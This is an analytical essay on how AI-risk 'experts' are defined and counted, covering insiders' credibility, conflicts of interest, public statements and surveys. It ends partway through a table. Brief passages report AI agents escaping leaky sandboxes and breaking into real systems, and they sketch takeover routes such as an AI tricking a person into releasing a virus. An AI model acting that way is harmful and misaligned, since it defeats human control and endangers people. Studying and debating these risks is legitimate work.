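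The second premise is only partly true, because an employee sees some of one company's evidence and none of its rivals'. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun told Fortune the agents that went rogue had escaped from leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He may be right, but his years at Meta gave him no inside knowledge of OpenAI's tests. A former employee's knowledge also soon goes out of date because the field moves so fast.

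Even complete access would leave a lot unexplained. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* quotes an expert panel led by Bengio, which likened today's models to growing brains or biological cells and said that developers have minimal ability to explain a model's decisions. Observing a model in the laboratory is also unlikely to show for certain how it will behave elsewhere. Insiders know more than outsiders about what existing models have done, but they have less of an advantage in predicting what a future model would do.

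The third premise is that a warning is a costly signal, one a person would be unlikely to send without a good reason. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the private evidence is alarming, and that a given researcher would publicly resign with a probability of 6% if it were and 1% if it were not. A resignation then multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4, and raises the probability to 60%. If the chance of resigning without alarming evidence were 4% instead, the odds would grow by a factor of only 1.5 and the probability would reach about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a warning is informative only if the speaker would have been much less likely to give it without alarming evidence.

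Unlike Coxon, who gave up a job, Hubinger kept his, though Hall describes his public agreement as "a move no public relations team would have signed off on". It may have hurt him less than it would have hurt someone at a company that denies the danger. Olson points out in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Anthropic's leaders have said for years that AI could destroy civilisation. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit to fear in private. If so, insiders' public statements understate their concern. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, backed Coxon's account of what developers believe.

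This is good evidence that some insiders are sincere. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and firm critic, writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon is well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and that at least some companies really do hold such fears. But he disputes what those beliefs are worth.

### Knowing how a species could be killed

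Marcus separates what Coxon is in a position to know from what is outside his expertise. Training models teaches a person about models, but there is less reason to think lab researchers have broad knowledge of how the world works. Marcus says doomers know "not the slightest thing about how war works", although they are in effect imagining a war between humans and machines. Even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need a way to kill every human, and Marcus has never seen anyone in that camp explain one convincingly.

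Splitting the estimate into steps shows how much this matters. Let S mean that someone builds superintelligence, T that it acts against human interests and escapes control, and K that everyone dies as a result. Then

P(extinction by this route) = P(S) × P(T given S) × P(K given S and T).

Experience at an AI company helps mainly with estimating the first two terms. Suppose an insider puts them at 50% and 40%, which gives a 20% chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence. The probability of extinction is then 10% if the last term is 50%, but only 1% if the last term is 5%. The insider can't use special knowledge to choose between those two answers, though a threshold of 5% would put them in different categories.

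Specialists in other fields have addressed the last term. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and that someone had to carry Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, into the site on a USB drive. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the security board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons or even worry about them. Xing observes that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and supply controls make such weapons hard to produce. He infers that a design is only a small part of what an attacker needs.

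These specialists know about obstacles that have stopped human attackers, but it is unclear how well the same obstacles would hold against superintelligence. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that an AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Nate Soares doubts that a war would be necessary, because an AI that wanted more computers and didn't care about people could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. Knowledge of past wars would then be of little use, but so would knowledge of current models, because no one has experience with superintelligence.

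Computer security is a partial exception, because AI agents have already broken into real systems. Security experts disagree too. Zack Korman, who moved into AI security from law, told Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that he worried about extinction as early as 2016 but now expects smaller disasters to give people chances to respond. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, sounded less confident when she told Hall that 10,000 agents working together would eventually "figure out a way". Hall notes that existing defences were developed to stop human attackers, who have to sleep.

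Marcus's objection is therefore a good reason not to let insiders settle the probability of extinction on their own, but it does not show that the probability is low. The objection also applies to Marcus, who is no more a specialist in war than Coxon is.

### Who gains from alarm

Another objection is that companies may profit from frightening people, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful, and that appeals to investors. Marcus writes that venture capitalists invest billions more every time someone says AI will kill everybody. In an earlier essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argued that talk of imminent AGI gave the companies free publicity and made governments eager to have the technology. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also questions whether the industry can be trusted to describe its own progress. Olson notes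 that Anthropic is preparing to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion.

According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), LeCun regards the warnings as a commercial strategy that encourages governments to restrict open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and so gives a few companies a profitable monopoly. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that he worries more about large firms shaping the rules to disadvantage new competitors than about extinction.

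Yampolskiy thinks AI developers have the opposite incentive. Their salaries, reputations and stock options depend on building AI without interference, which gives them a motive to believe it is harmless. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), his survey of the reasons people dismiss the danger, compares them to tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe and oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate.

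Both incentives are plausible, so a conflict of interest doesn't show which way an insider's opinion is biased. The content of a statement can help show this. A claim that AI will soon be enormously powerful could serve as advertising, but Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which is much harder to read that way. Resigning also benefits an employee less obviously than a warning benefits the company.

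Excluding everyone with a financial interest would remove most current insiders. It would also remove LeCun, who thinks AI needs a different design from today's language models and has founded a company, AMI Labs, to work on one. Requiring both inside experience and complete independence from the industry would leave few experts.

### Outsiders and the wrong experts

A strict rule also excludes philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who developed much of the case for taking existential risk seriously. Insiders' worries partly rest on such work. Marcus presumes that Coxon relies on something like the argument in the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, neither of whom has helped build a frontier model. If so, the rule would count Coxon's view while excluding the people who developed the reasoning behind it.

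A narrow definition also excludes sceptical outsiders. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and must learn about the world by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. Neither argument depends on private data, so readers can judge both without knowing where Pinker and Alexander have worked. Readers who lack the time or background to judge the arguments may still need credentials as a rough guide, which is the best reason for a narrow definition.

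Credentials can also be a poor guide for long periods. Yampolskiy recalls a panel that the main American association of AI researchers set up in 2009 to consider the long-term future. Its members were sceptical about an explosion of ever greater intelligence and about any large-scale loss of control. Anyone who counted only credentialed AI researchers then would have concluded that there was little to discuss. Many researchers with impeccable credentials, including Hinton, have since changed their minds.

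Yampolskiy accepts that expertise matters but says people consult the "wrong experts". Most AI researchers specialise in areas such as computer vision or pattern recognition, and building AI is a different skill from making it safe. A person may know everything about cement, he writes, without knowing where a building's emergency exits should go. His test would discount LeCun and Kaplan despite their long careers, along with psychologists such as Pinker. It would count Yudkowsky and Soares, whom the strict insider rule excludes.

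There is some evidence that AI researchers know little about safety research. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 58% of the AI experts surveyed were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Most also did not know "instrumental convergence", the argument that surviving and gaining resources help achieve almost any goal. (The paper gives 63% as unfamiliar in one place and only 21% as familiar in another, which don't quite match.) Experts who knew such concepts tended to see more risk, and the paper suggests that scepticism may come from not having read the arguments.

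People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the subject implausible are unlikely to make a career of it. Safety specialists know more about the subject than other people, but their agreement that AI is dangerous may be partly a result of who enters the field. Yampolskiy makes the problem worse by defining sceptics as people who doubt the consensus of the AI safety community, and so assumes that the community is the right judge.

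Safety experience does not always lead to alarm about extinction. Khlaaf worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI, so Yampolskiy could hardly dismiss her as the wrong kind of expert, yet she rejects the extinction estimates as unscientific. Her training is in the safety of engineered systems, whereas Hubinger studies how to give AI the right goals. Both fields are called "AI safety", so a rule for who counts as an expert that used the term would have to specify whether it meant one or both.

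### The certainty trough

The case for insiders also assumes that the people closest to a technology judge it best. Sociologists have studied the related question of how closeness affects confidence. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that it is an oversimplification to expect those nearest a technology to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it. His idea grew out of earlier research on nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions had gone into them. Officials who only used the figures were more confident. People further away, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, which competed with missiles for money, had many doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the line starts high, dips in the middle to form the "certainty trough", and rises again.

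In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI. They surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 and concluded that those closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. On this view, the confident predictions that dominate public debate come largely from people one step removed from the research, and a narrow definition of expertise would help only if it picked out the researchers who do the work.

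The survey gives this conclusion limited support. It found a wide range of opinions, but that doesn't show that individual respondents were uncertain. If half of a group were sure that AI is harmless and half were sure that it is deadly, opinions would vary widely but nobody would be uncertain. The survey also compared universities, firms and the public sector, but did not separate people who train the most advanced models from other researchers in industry. About 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organisations. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which shows a difference in concern but not who was more certain.

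It can also be hard to say who is close to the work. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that people who build models are hard to tell apart from people who use them, because people at several sites work on the same model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting flaws in their own models. A researcher who trains a language model may likewise miss faults that an outside tester finds.

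Marks describes a pattern at AI companies that looks very different from the trough. Writing in a personal capacity after Coxon's resignation, he said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Even if senior staff are the people closest to the technology, Marks and MacKenzie could both be right, because someone can be more concerned about extinction while being less certain how likely it is. For example, a junior researcher might put extinction at 2% and be surprised if the right figure lay outside 1–3%, while a senior colleague might say 15% but consider anything from 1% to 50% defensible.

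They conflict only if senior staff are also more certain, and perhaps not even then. A research director who spends the day in meetings and relies on other people's results may be one step removed in MacKenzie's sense, despite outranking the person running the experiments. Marks's pattern could also be explained more simply by who joined Anthropic early. Its founders wanted a more safety-conscious company than OpenAI, so early employees may have been especially worried, and they are often senior now. Marks gave no figures, so it is impossible to tell how strong the pattern is or whether it holds at other companies.

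An anonymous survey inside several AI companies could settle most of this. It would ask technical staff for a probability of extinction by a fixed date and the range they consider reasonable, and record their rank, when they joined and how much they work directly with unreleased models. It would put the same questions to engineers at other firms who build products on these companies' models. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, the product engineers should give the narrowest ranges and the hands-on researchers wider ones. If Marks is right, the probabilities should rise with rank, and comparing people who joined in the same year would show whether early recruitment explains the rise.

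Asking the same people again after a promotion, or after they start work on a new model, would be better still. If their estimates went up after they gained access, the private evidence probably persuaded them, and the argument for insiders depends on that. If they were already worried when they arrived, their agreement more likely reflects whom the companies hire. Anonymity would be essential if, as Coxon says, people speak more freely in private. Even a clear result would show only how insiders form their views, not whether those views are right, since people can work closely with a technology and be confident about it but still be wrong.

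### The two definitions together

The table below combines the two definitions, with a 1% threshold for the broad one. A person meets the narrow definition only if they are a current or former insider.

| | Gives extinction at least 1% | Near-zero estimate, or a critic who gives none |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | Geoffrey Hinton, Evan Hubinger | Yann LeCun, Heidy Khlaaf |
| **Not an insider** | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares | Steven Pinker, Paris Marx |

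A broad definition counts everyone in the left-hand column as worried. The narrow rule removes Yudkowsky and Soares and leaves Hinton and Hubinger. Applying the rule consistently means also counting LeCun and Khlaaf. Someone who cites Hubinger because he works at Anthropic needs a reason other than credentials to ignore LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta. The same is true of a sceptic who cites LeCun's credentials and ignores Hinton's.

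LeCun and Khlaaf are in the same cell for different reasons. LeCun's recent remarks leave little doubt that he is below the threshold, whereas Khlaaf objects to making such estimates, so her position does not imply an estimate of zero. Vardi belongs in the bottom row, but his column is unclear because "very unlikely" could mean 3% or 0.1%.

Small changes to the required credential move people between rows. If only current employees of the leading companies count, Hubinger is the only person in the table who qualifies. If the credential is a Turing Award, Hubinger and Khlaaf drop out, and Bengio, whom the strict insider rule excludes, joins Hinton and LeCun. Requiring work on AI safety would bring in Yudkowsky and Soares and remove LeCun. It would probably also remove Hinton, because he made his name by building AI. Requiring knowledge of biology or nuclear weapons would leave the top row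 empty until someone added specialists such as Xing and Lin.

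## What signing a public statement shows about a person's view

Many experts never give a probability, so journalists and campaigners often classify them by the public statements they have signed. A signature is easy to check and has a date, but it shows only that the person accepted a particular text. Three well-known statements about AI risk differ greatly in what their signers accepted. None gives a probability, and only the first mentions extinction.

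### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signers from outside the field included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the musician Grimes and a former prime minister of Nepal.

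The AI researcher David Krueger suggested a one-sentence statement because it could win broader agreement than a long letter. According to the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks.

A sincere signer believes that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing it deserves priority, so they were not an AI risk sceptic when they signed. But signing shows almost nothing about how probable they think extinction is. The statement ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, and a person can want governments to work on all three without expecting any of them to kill everyone. Moshe Vardi, who calls extinction "very unlikely", and Hinton, whose personal impression is above 50%, could both sign without contradicting themselves. Signing makes each of them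 a doomer in the plausible sense, but it doesn't show whether either puts the probability at 1% or more, let alone 10%.

Signing also doesn't show what a signer wants done. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the next generation of AI systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign it and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune (2023) reported. Altman and Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, both signed the May statement. It didn't mention a pause, so people on both sides of that question could accept it.

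News coverage focused on the company leaders. DW's headline described the signers as "top AI executives", and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A blog post, *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’*, called the statement self-serving and accused Altman of resisting any regulation he had not helped to write, while conceding that this might be too cynical. Similar doubts returned in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation shortly before their companies hoped to go public. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such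 as AI in warfare.

These suspicions are a good reason to give executives' signatures little weight as evidence of their beliefs. The company leaders gave up almost nothing by signing, and the text did not oblige them to change anything. But the suspicions don't apply to most of the professors on the list, or to Hinton, who had just left Google. Without the executives, the list would still include many researchers who thought the risk deserved priority.

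### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They warned that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. More than 1,100 people had signed by the end of the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures.

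The statement asked governments to have the means to slow AI progress ready in case they were needed. It did not call for a pause, and Shivam notes in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that it did not even propose slowing the development of today's models. Company leaders found the request easy to support. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

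In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the organisers for wording that let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares dislikes this wording because, he says, the public will take "address emerging risks" to mean AI agents breaking out of test environments, while many signers are thinking of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thinks this was the right choice, since a blunter text would have attracted fewer important names. The ambiguity makes each signature less informative about the signer's view.

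The signers' comments show that the text was compatible with different views. The list that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* includes 70 comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing a potentially extreme measure that "we may never need". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, feared that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

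Some signers were not writing about extinction. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the most advanced models' hacking abilities, but worried that even moderately capable ones could attack hospitals and schools. A signer at Anthropic listed risks to safety, jobs, democratic institutions and the environment. Counting every signature as a warning of extinction would misclassify some of these people.

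The list also grouped together people who soon acted very differently. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had both signed it, but Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and Hubinger stayed. The same month, Amodei went further than the July text and called for a slowdown, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*.

### The statement against Anthropic

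The third statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, is about a company, Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety released it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its own safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

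The petition accuses Anthropic of inconsistency, so a signer doesn't have to believe the company's warning. People who think AI will probably kill everyone can sign because they see the company as reckless, and so can people who think the danger is imaginary and see the company as frightening the public to gain power. Tegmark gave a reason of the first kind when he told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn in public of human extinction within a decade but are "pedal to the metal" in private (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026).

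The signers cover almost the whole range of opinion on extinction. They include Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, and Steven Pinker, who disputes the idea of intelligence on which much of the worry rests. Soares also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon (better known as Beff Jezos), who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Émile Torres, a philosopher who had argued against the 2023 statement and suggested that it was ideologically motivated, signed this one alongside Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published both. Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

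Some commentators classified the signers anyway. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* attributes the statement to "a group of prominent AI doomers" and names Tegmark, Hendrycks, Soares and the leaders of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The label is reasonable for those people, but the article applies it to the whole group by leaving out signers such as Pinker and Verdon. It also describes the statement as the work of a faction that wants to stop AI development altogether, the opposite of what Verdon wants.

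Signers of the 2023 statement were also on opposite sides of this one. Tegmark and Amodei both agreed in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Three years later, Tegmark urged investors to think carefully before buying shares in Amodei's company.

### Why names are missing

Inferring scepticism from a missing signature is just as risky. In 2023 the inference was correct for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Center for AI Safety specifically noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*, and LeCun had recently written that AI researchers mostly respond to "prophecies of doom" by face-palming. That remark showed he was a sceptic, and without it his missing signature could have had many explanations.

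Not signing a statement doesn't always mean that a person is unconcerned about AI. Elon Musk, for example, signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause but not the May statement, and in September 2026 he publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Gary Marcus didn't sign in May 2023 either, although he had just urged the US Senate to regulate AI more strictly, as The Decoder noted. Marcus does doubt that AI will kill everyone, so his missing signature fit his view on extinction, but it didn't mean he was relaxed about AI.

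Some people are not eligible to sign a statement. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, was only for employees of AI companies, which excluded Soares, Hinton and Bengio. Others have strong reasons not to sign. Few people would expect Hubinger to sign a text calling his employer unsafe, however worried he is. This pressure may extend beyond employees. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic's leaders are almost the only funders of AI safety work, and that researchers avoid criticising the company for fear of losing money or career opportunities. The Center has an interest in saying this, because it makes a short list of supporters look less like a sign of disagreement. But the incentive is plausible, and it would affect many of the people who worry most about extinction.

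Even an expert who was free to sign a statement and chose not to may have objected to its wording, the requested policy, the organiser or the other signatories. A missing signature therefore becomes useful evidence of the expert's view once the expert explains it.

### Counting signatures

A long list of signatories can also suggest that a profession agrees. Two days after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Axios wrote in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that America's "AI architects" were converging on a "chilling consensus" that the pace of progress might soon demand a slowdown. Axios had other evidence, including a remark by Altman about the need to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* alone could not have supported the claim, because its signatories asked only for preparation and most employees had not signed it.

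Andrew Trask compared the number of signers on the first evening with the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for three of the companies. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

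These percentages don't measure agreement either. If nobody signs a text they disagree with, then

share who signed = share who agree × share of those in agreement who sign.

The total of 4.2% could mean that 90% of employees agreed and about one in 22 of them signed, or that 10% agreed and 42% of them signed. The list doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The fivefold gap between Anthropic and Google could likewise mean that Anthropic's staff are more worried, or only that more of them heard about the statement or felt safe signing it. Anthropic's endorsement probably raised its share, though OpenAI also endorsed the statement and had a much lower share.

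Who signs also depends on whom the organisers approach. Mowshowitz thinks that efforts to collect signatures focused on senior people, and notes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed, which makes the list more impressive but less typical of the workforce. The signers also include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, who are not insiders in the strict sense because they have no obvious claim to the special knowledge that might justify giving insiders' views extra weight. Of the 1,134 people on the copied list, 267 signed anonymously, which suggests that others may have agreed but preferred to leave no record.

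The other two statements are even harder to turn into a percentage. In 2023 the organisers published only the names of signers who met a certain standard, because they thought this would give the statement more authority. In November 2026 anyone could apply to sign through an online form, and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included mathematicians, novelists and lawyers, so that number can't be expressed as a share of any one profession.

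None of the organisers published how many people they had asked or how many had declined. A list of 400 signatures would look the same whether they had invited 500 researchers or 20,000, but the two cases would be quite different evidence. Knowing how many people refused would help, especially if they gave their reasons, but it would not show what the profession thinks if the organisers had mainly invited people they expected to agree. Estimating the share of worried experts therefore requires a representative sample.

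## How survey samples and questions change the share of worried experts

Two surveys of AI researchers are large enough to suggest how common worry about extinction is, but people have read them as opposites. In January 2024, headlines based on a survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. More than half of the respondents had given at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. A later survey by University College London (UCL) seemed to contradict this. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not", because only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

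AI Impacts collected its survey answers in October 2023 and UCL in June and July 2024, so neither survey shows how researchers reacted to the events of 2026, such as AI agents breaking into real companies' systems or Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The two surveys seem to contradict each other mostly because their questions differed.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts selected experts by publication record for the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). The team found email addresses for about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded. To attract people with no special interest in AI risk, the team offered $50, sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI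 progress".

The survey had two kinds of question about disaster. In one, which went to everyone, respondents were to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

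Each respondent also received one of three questions, chosen at random, that were more direct. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first, general version asked about "future AI advances" causing this, the second asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it, and the third repeated the general version with a limit of 100 years.

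| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The mean for the last question was 9%. The means are higher than the medians because some people gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that answers to the general version ranged from 0% to 100%. The mean of 14.4% that Grey and Segerie quote also comes from this survey.

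On the last question, 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, and a majority did so on each of the other questions too. A broad definition with a threshold of 5% therefore counts most of this sample as worried, if severe disempowerment counts as doom. With a threshold of 10%, whether most of the sample counts as worried depends on which question is used.

The paper describes the 10% shares in one place as respondents who gave "greater than" 10%, and elsewhere as those who gave "at least" 10%. "At least" must be right for the question about control, because the share was 51% and the median answer was not above 10%.

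The answers also don't fit together as probabilities should. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the disaster, so disaster from loss of control can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Yet the share of people who gave it at least 10% was four points higher. Different people answered the two versions and the gap could be chance, but the results show no sign of the lower share that a narrower question should produce. The last question assumed that extremely capable machines will exist, which ought to raise the probability of disaster, but it had the lowest share of people giving at least 10%. People may put less on the worst outcome when they divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked about it alone.

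The same survey could have supported reassuring headlines. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of the 671 people who answered a question about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% said these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher could count as worried under the threshold rule while being optimistic overall and dismissive of other people's concerns.

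### The dispute over framing

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher expects. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

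This criticism of the question about five outcomes is fair. Someone who thinks such machines are impossible still has to divide 100% among their consequences, and quoting the answer without the condition exaggerates that person's concern. But the three direct questions don't assume such machines will exist, and they produced higher shares at 10%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The version about human inability to control AI includes a mechanism, though a vague one, and respondents who received it were no less worried than the others. A detailed scenario might still have produced lower estimates.

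AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, says that the questions did not all push respondents towards thinking about extinction. Half of the respondents saw a list of more ordinary risks, including misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction from AI. Comparing their answers with those of the other half would directly test whether the order mattered.

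Dietterich's refusal points to another possible bias. If researchers who dislike the subject leave when they see the questions, the remaining sample will make the profession look more worried than it is. Of the people who began answering, 95% finished, but another 492 opened the survey and answered nothing. If all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to about 49%. They can't all have left because they disliked the subject, but even this extreme assumption changes the result by only nine points.

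The people who never opened the survey are a bigger uncertainty because there were so many of them. With a response rate of 15%,

share of all researchers = 0.15 × share of respondents + 0.85 × share of non-respondents.

If 58% of respondents but only 30% of non-respondents would give at least 5%, the share of all researchers is about 34%. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Women, people in industry and highly cited researchers were less likely to respond, but most of these characteristics had no significant link to how people expected advanced AI to turn out.

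AI Impacts has better evidence that committed doomers did not produce the result. Respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Sceptics could still have skipped the survey because they disapproved of it. In the 2024 round, two of the 12 non-respondents who gave a reason said they wanted to prevent harmful consequences of such research, but 12 people are too few to estimate how common that motive is.

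Dietterich also doubts that respondents analyse the risk carefully. That is a good reason not to use their answers as forecasts, and Grace and colleagues agree that AI experts are not experts in forecasting. Careful analysis matters less when counting opinions, because people can hold an opinion without it. But some respondents may have had no opinion until they saw the question. Only about 10% said that the social effects of such machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

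People's on-the-spot estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers reacted as strongly, hardly any of their estimates would reach even a 1% threshold.

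AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. These points reasonably suggest that most answers of 10% or 20% express real concern. They are less convincing for 5%, which a researcher with no settled view might choose because it sounds small. That researcher would meet a 5% threshold but may never have worried about extinction before the survey.

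### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space for the answer, rather than asking for probabilities. They argue that asking researchers for predictions treats them as though they had privileged access to the future, and reveals little about how uncertain they are or how much their views differ.

The UCL team also used a wider definition of an AI researcher. It listed 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024, then invited a random 99,516 of them, without offering payment. This brought in scientists who use AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, as well as people who build it. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished and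 4,260 ended up in the analysis, about 4.3% of those invited. UCL's sample is larger than that of AI Impacts but is a smaller share of the people invited, so non-response could distort it at least as much.

A total of 3,718 people answered the question about their main worry. After failing to sort the answers with software, the team read them and assigned each between one and three of 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people.

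The number of people counted as worried about something like extinction depends on where the coders drew the lines between categories. Four other categories could include people with similar fears.

| Category | Share of answers | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
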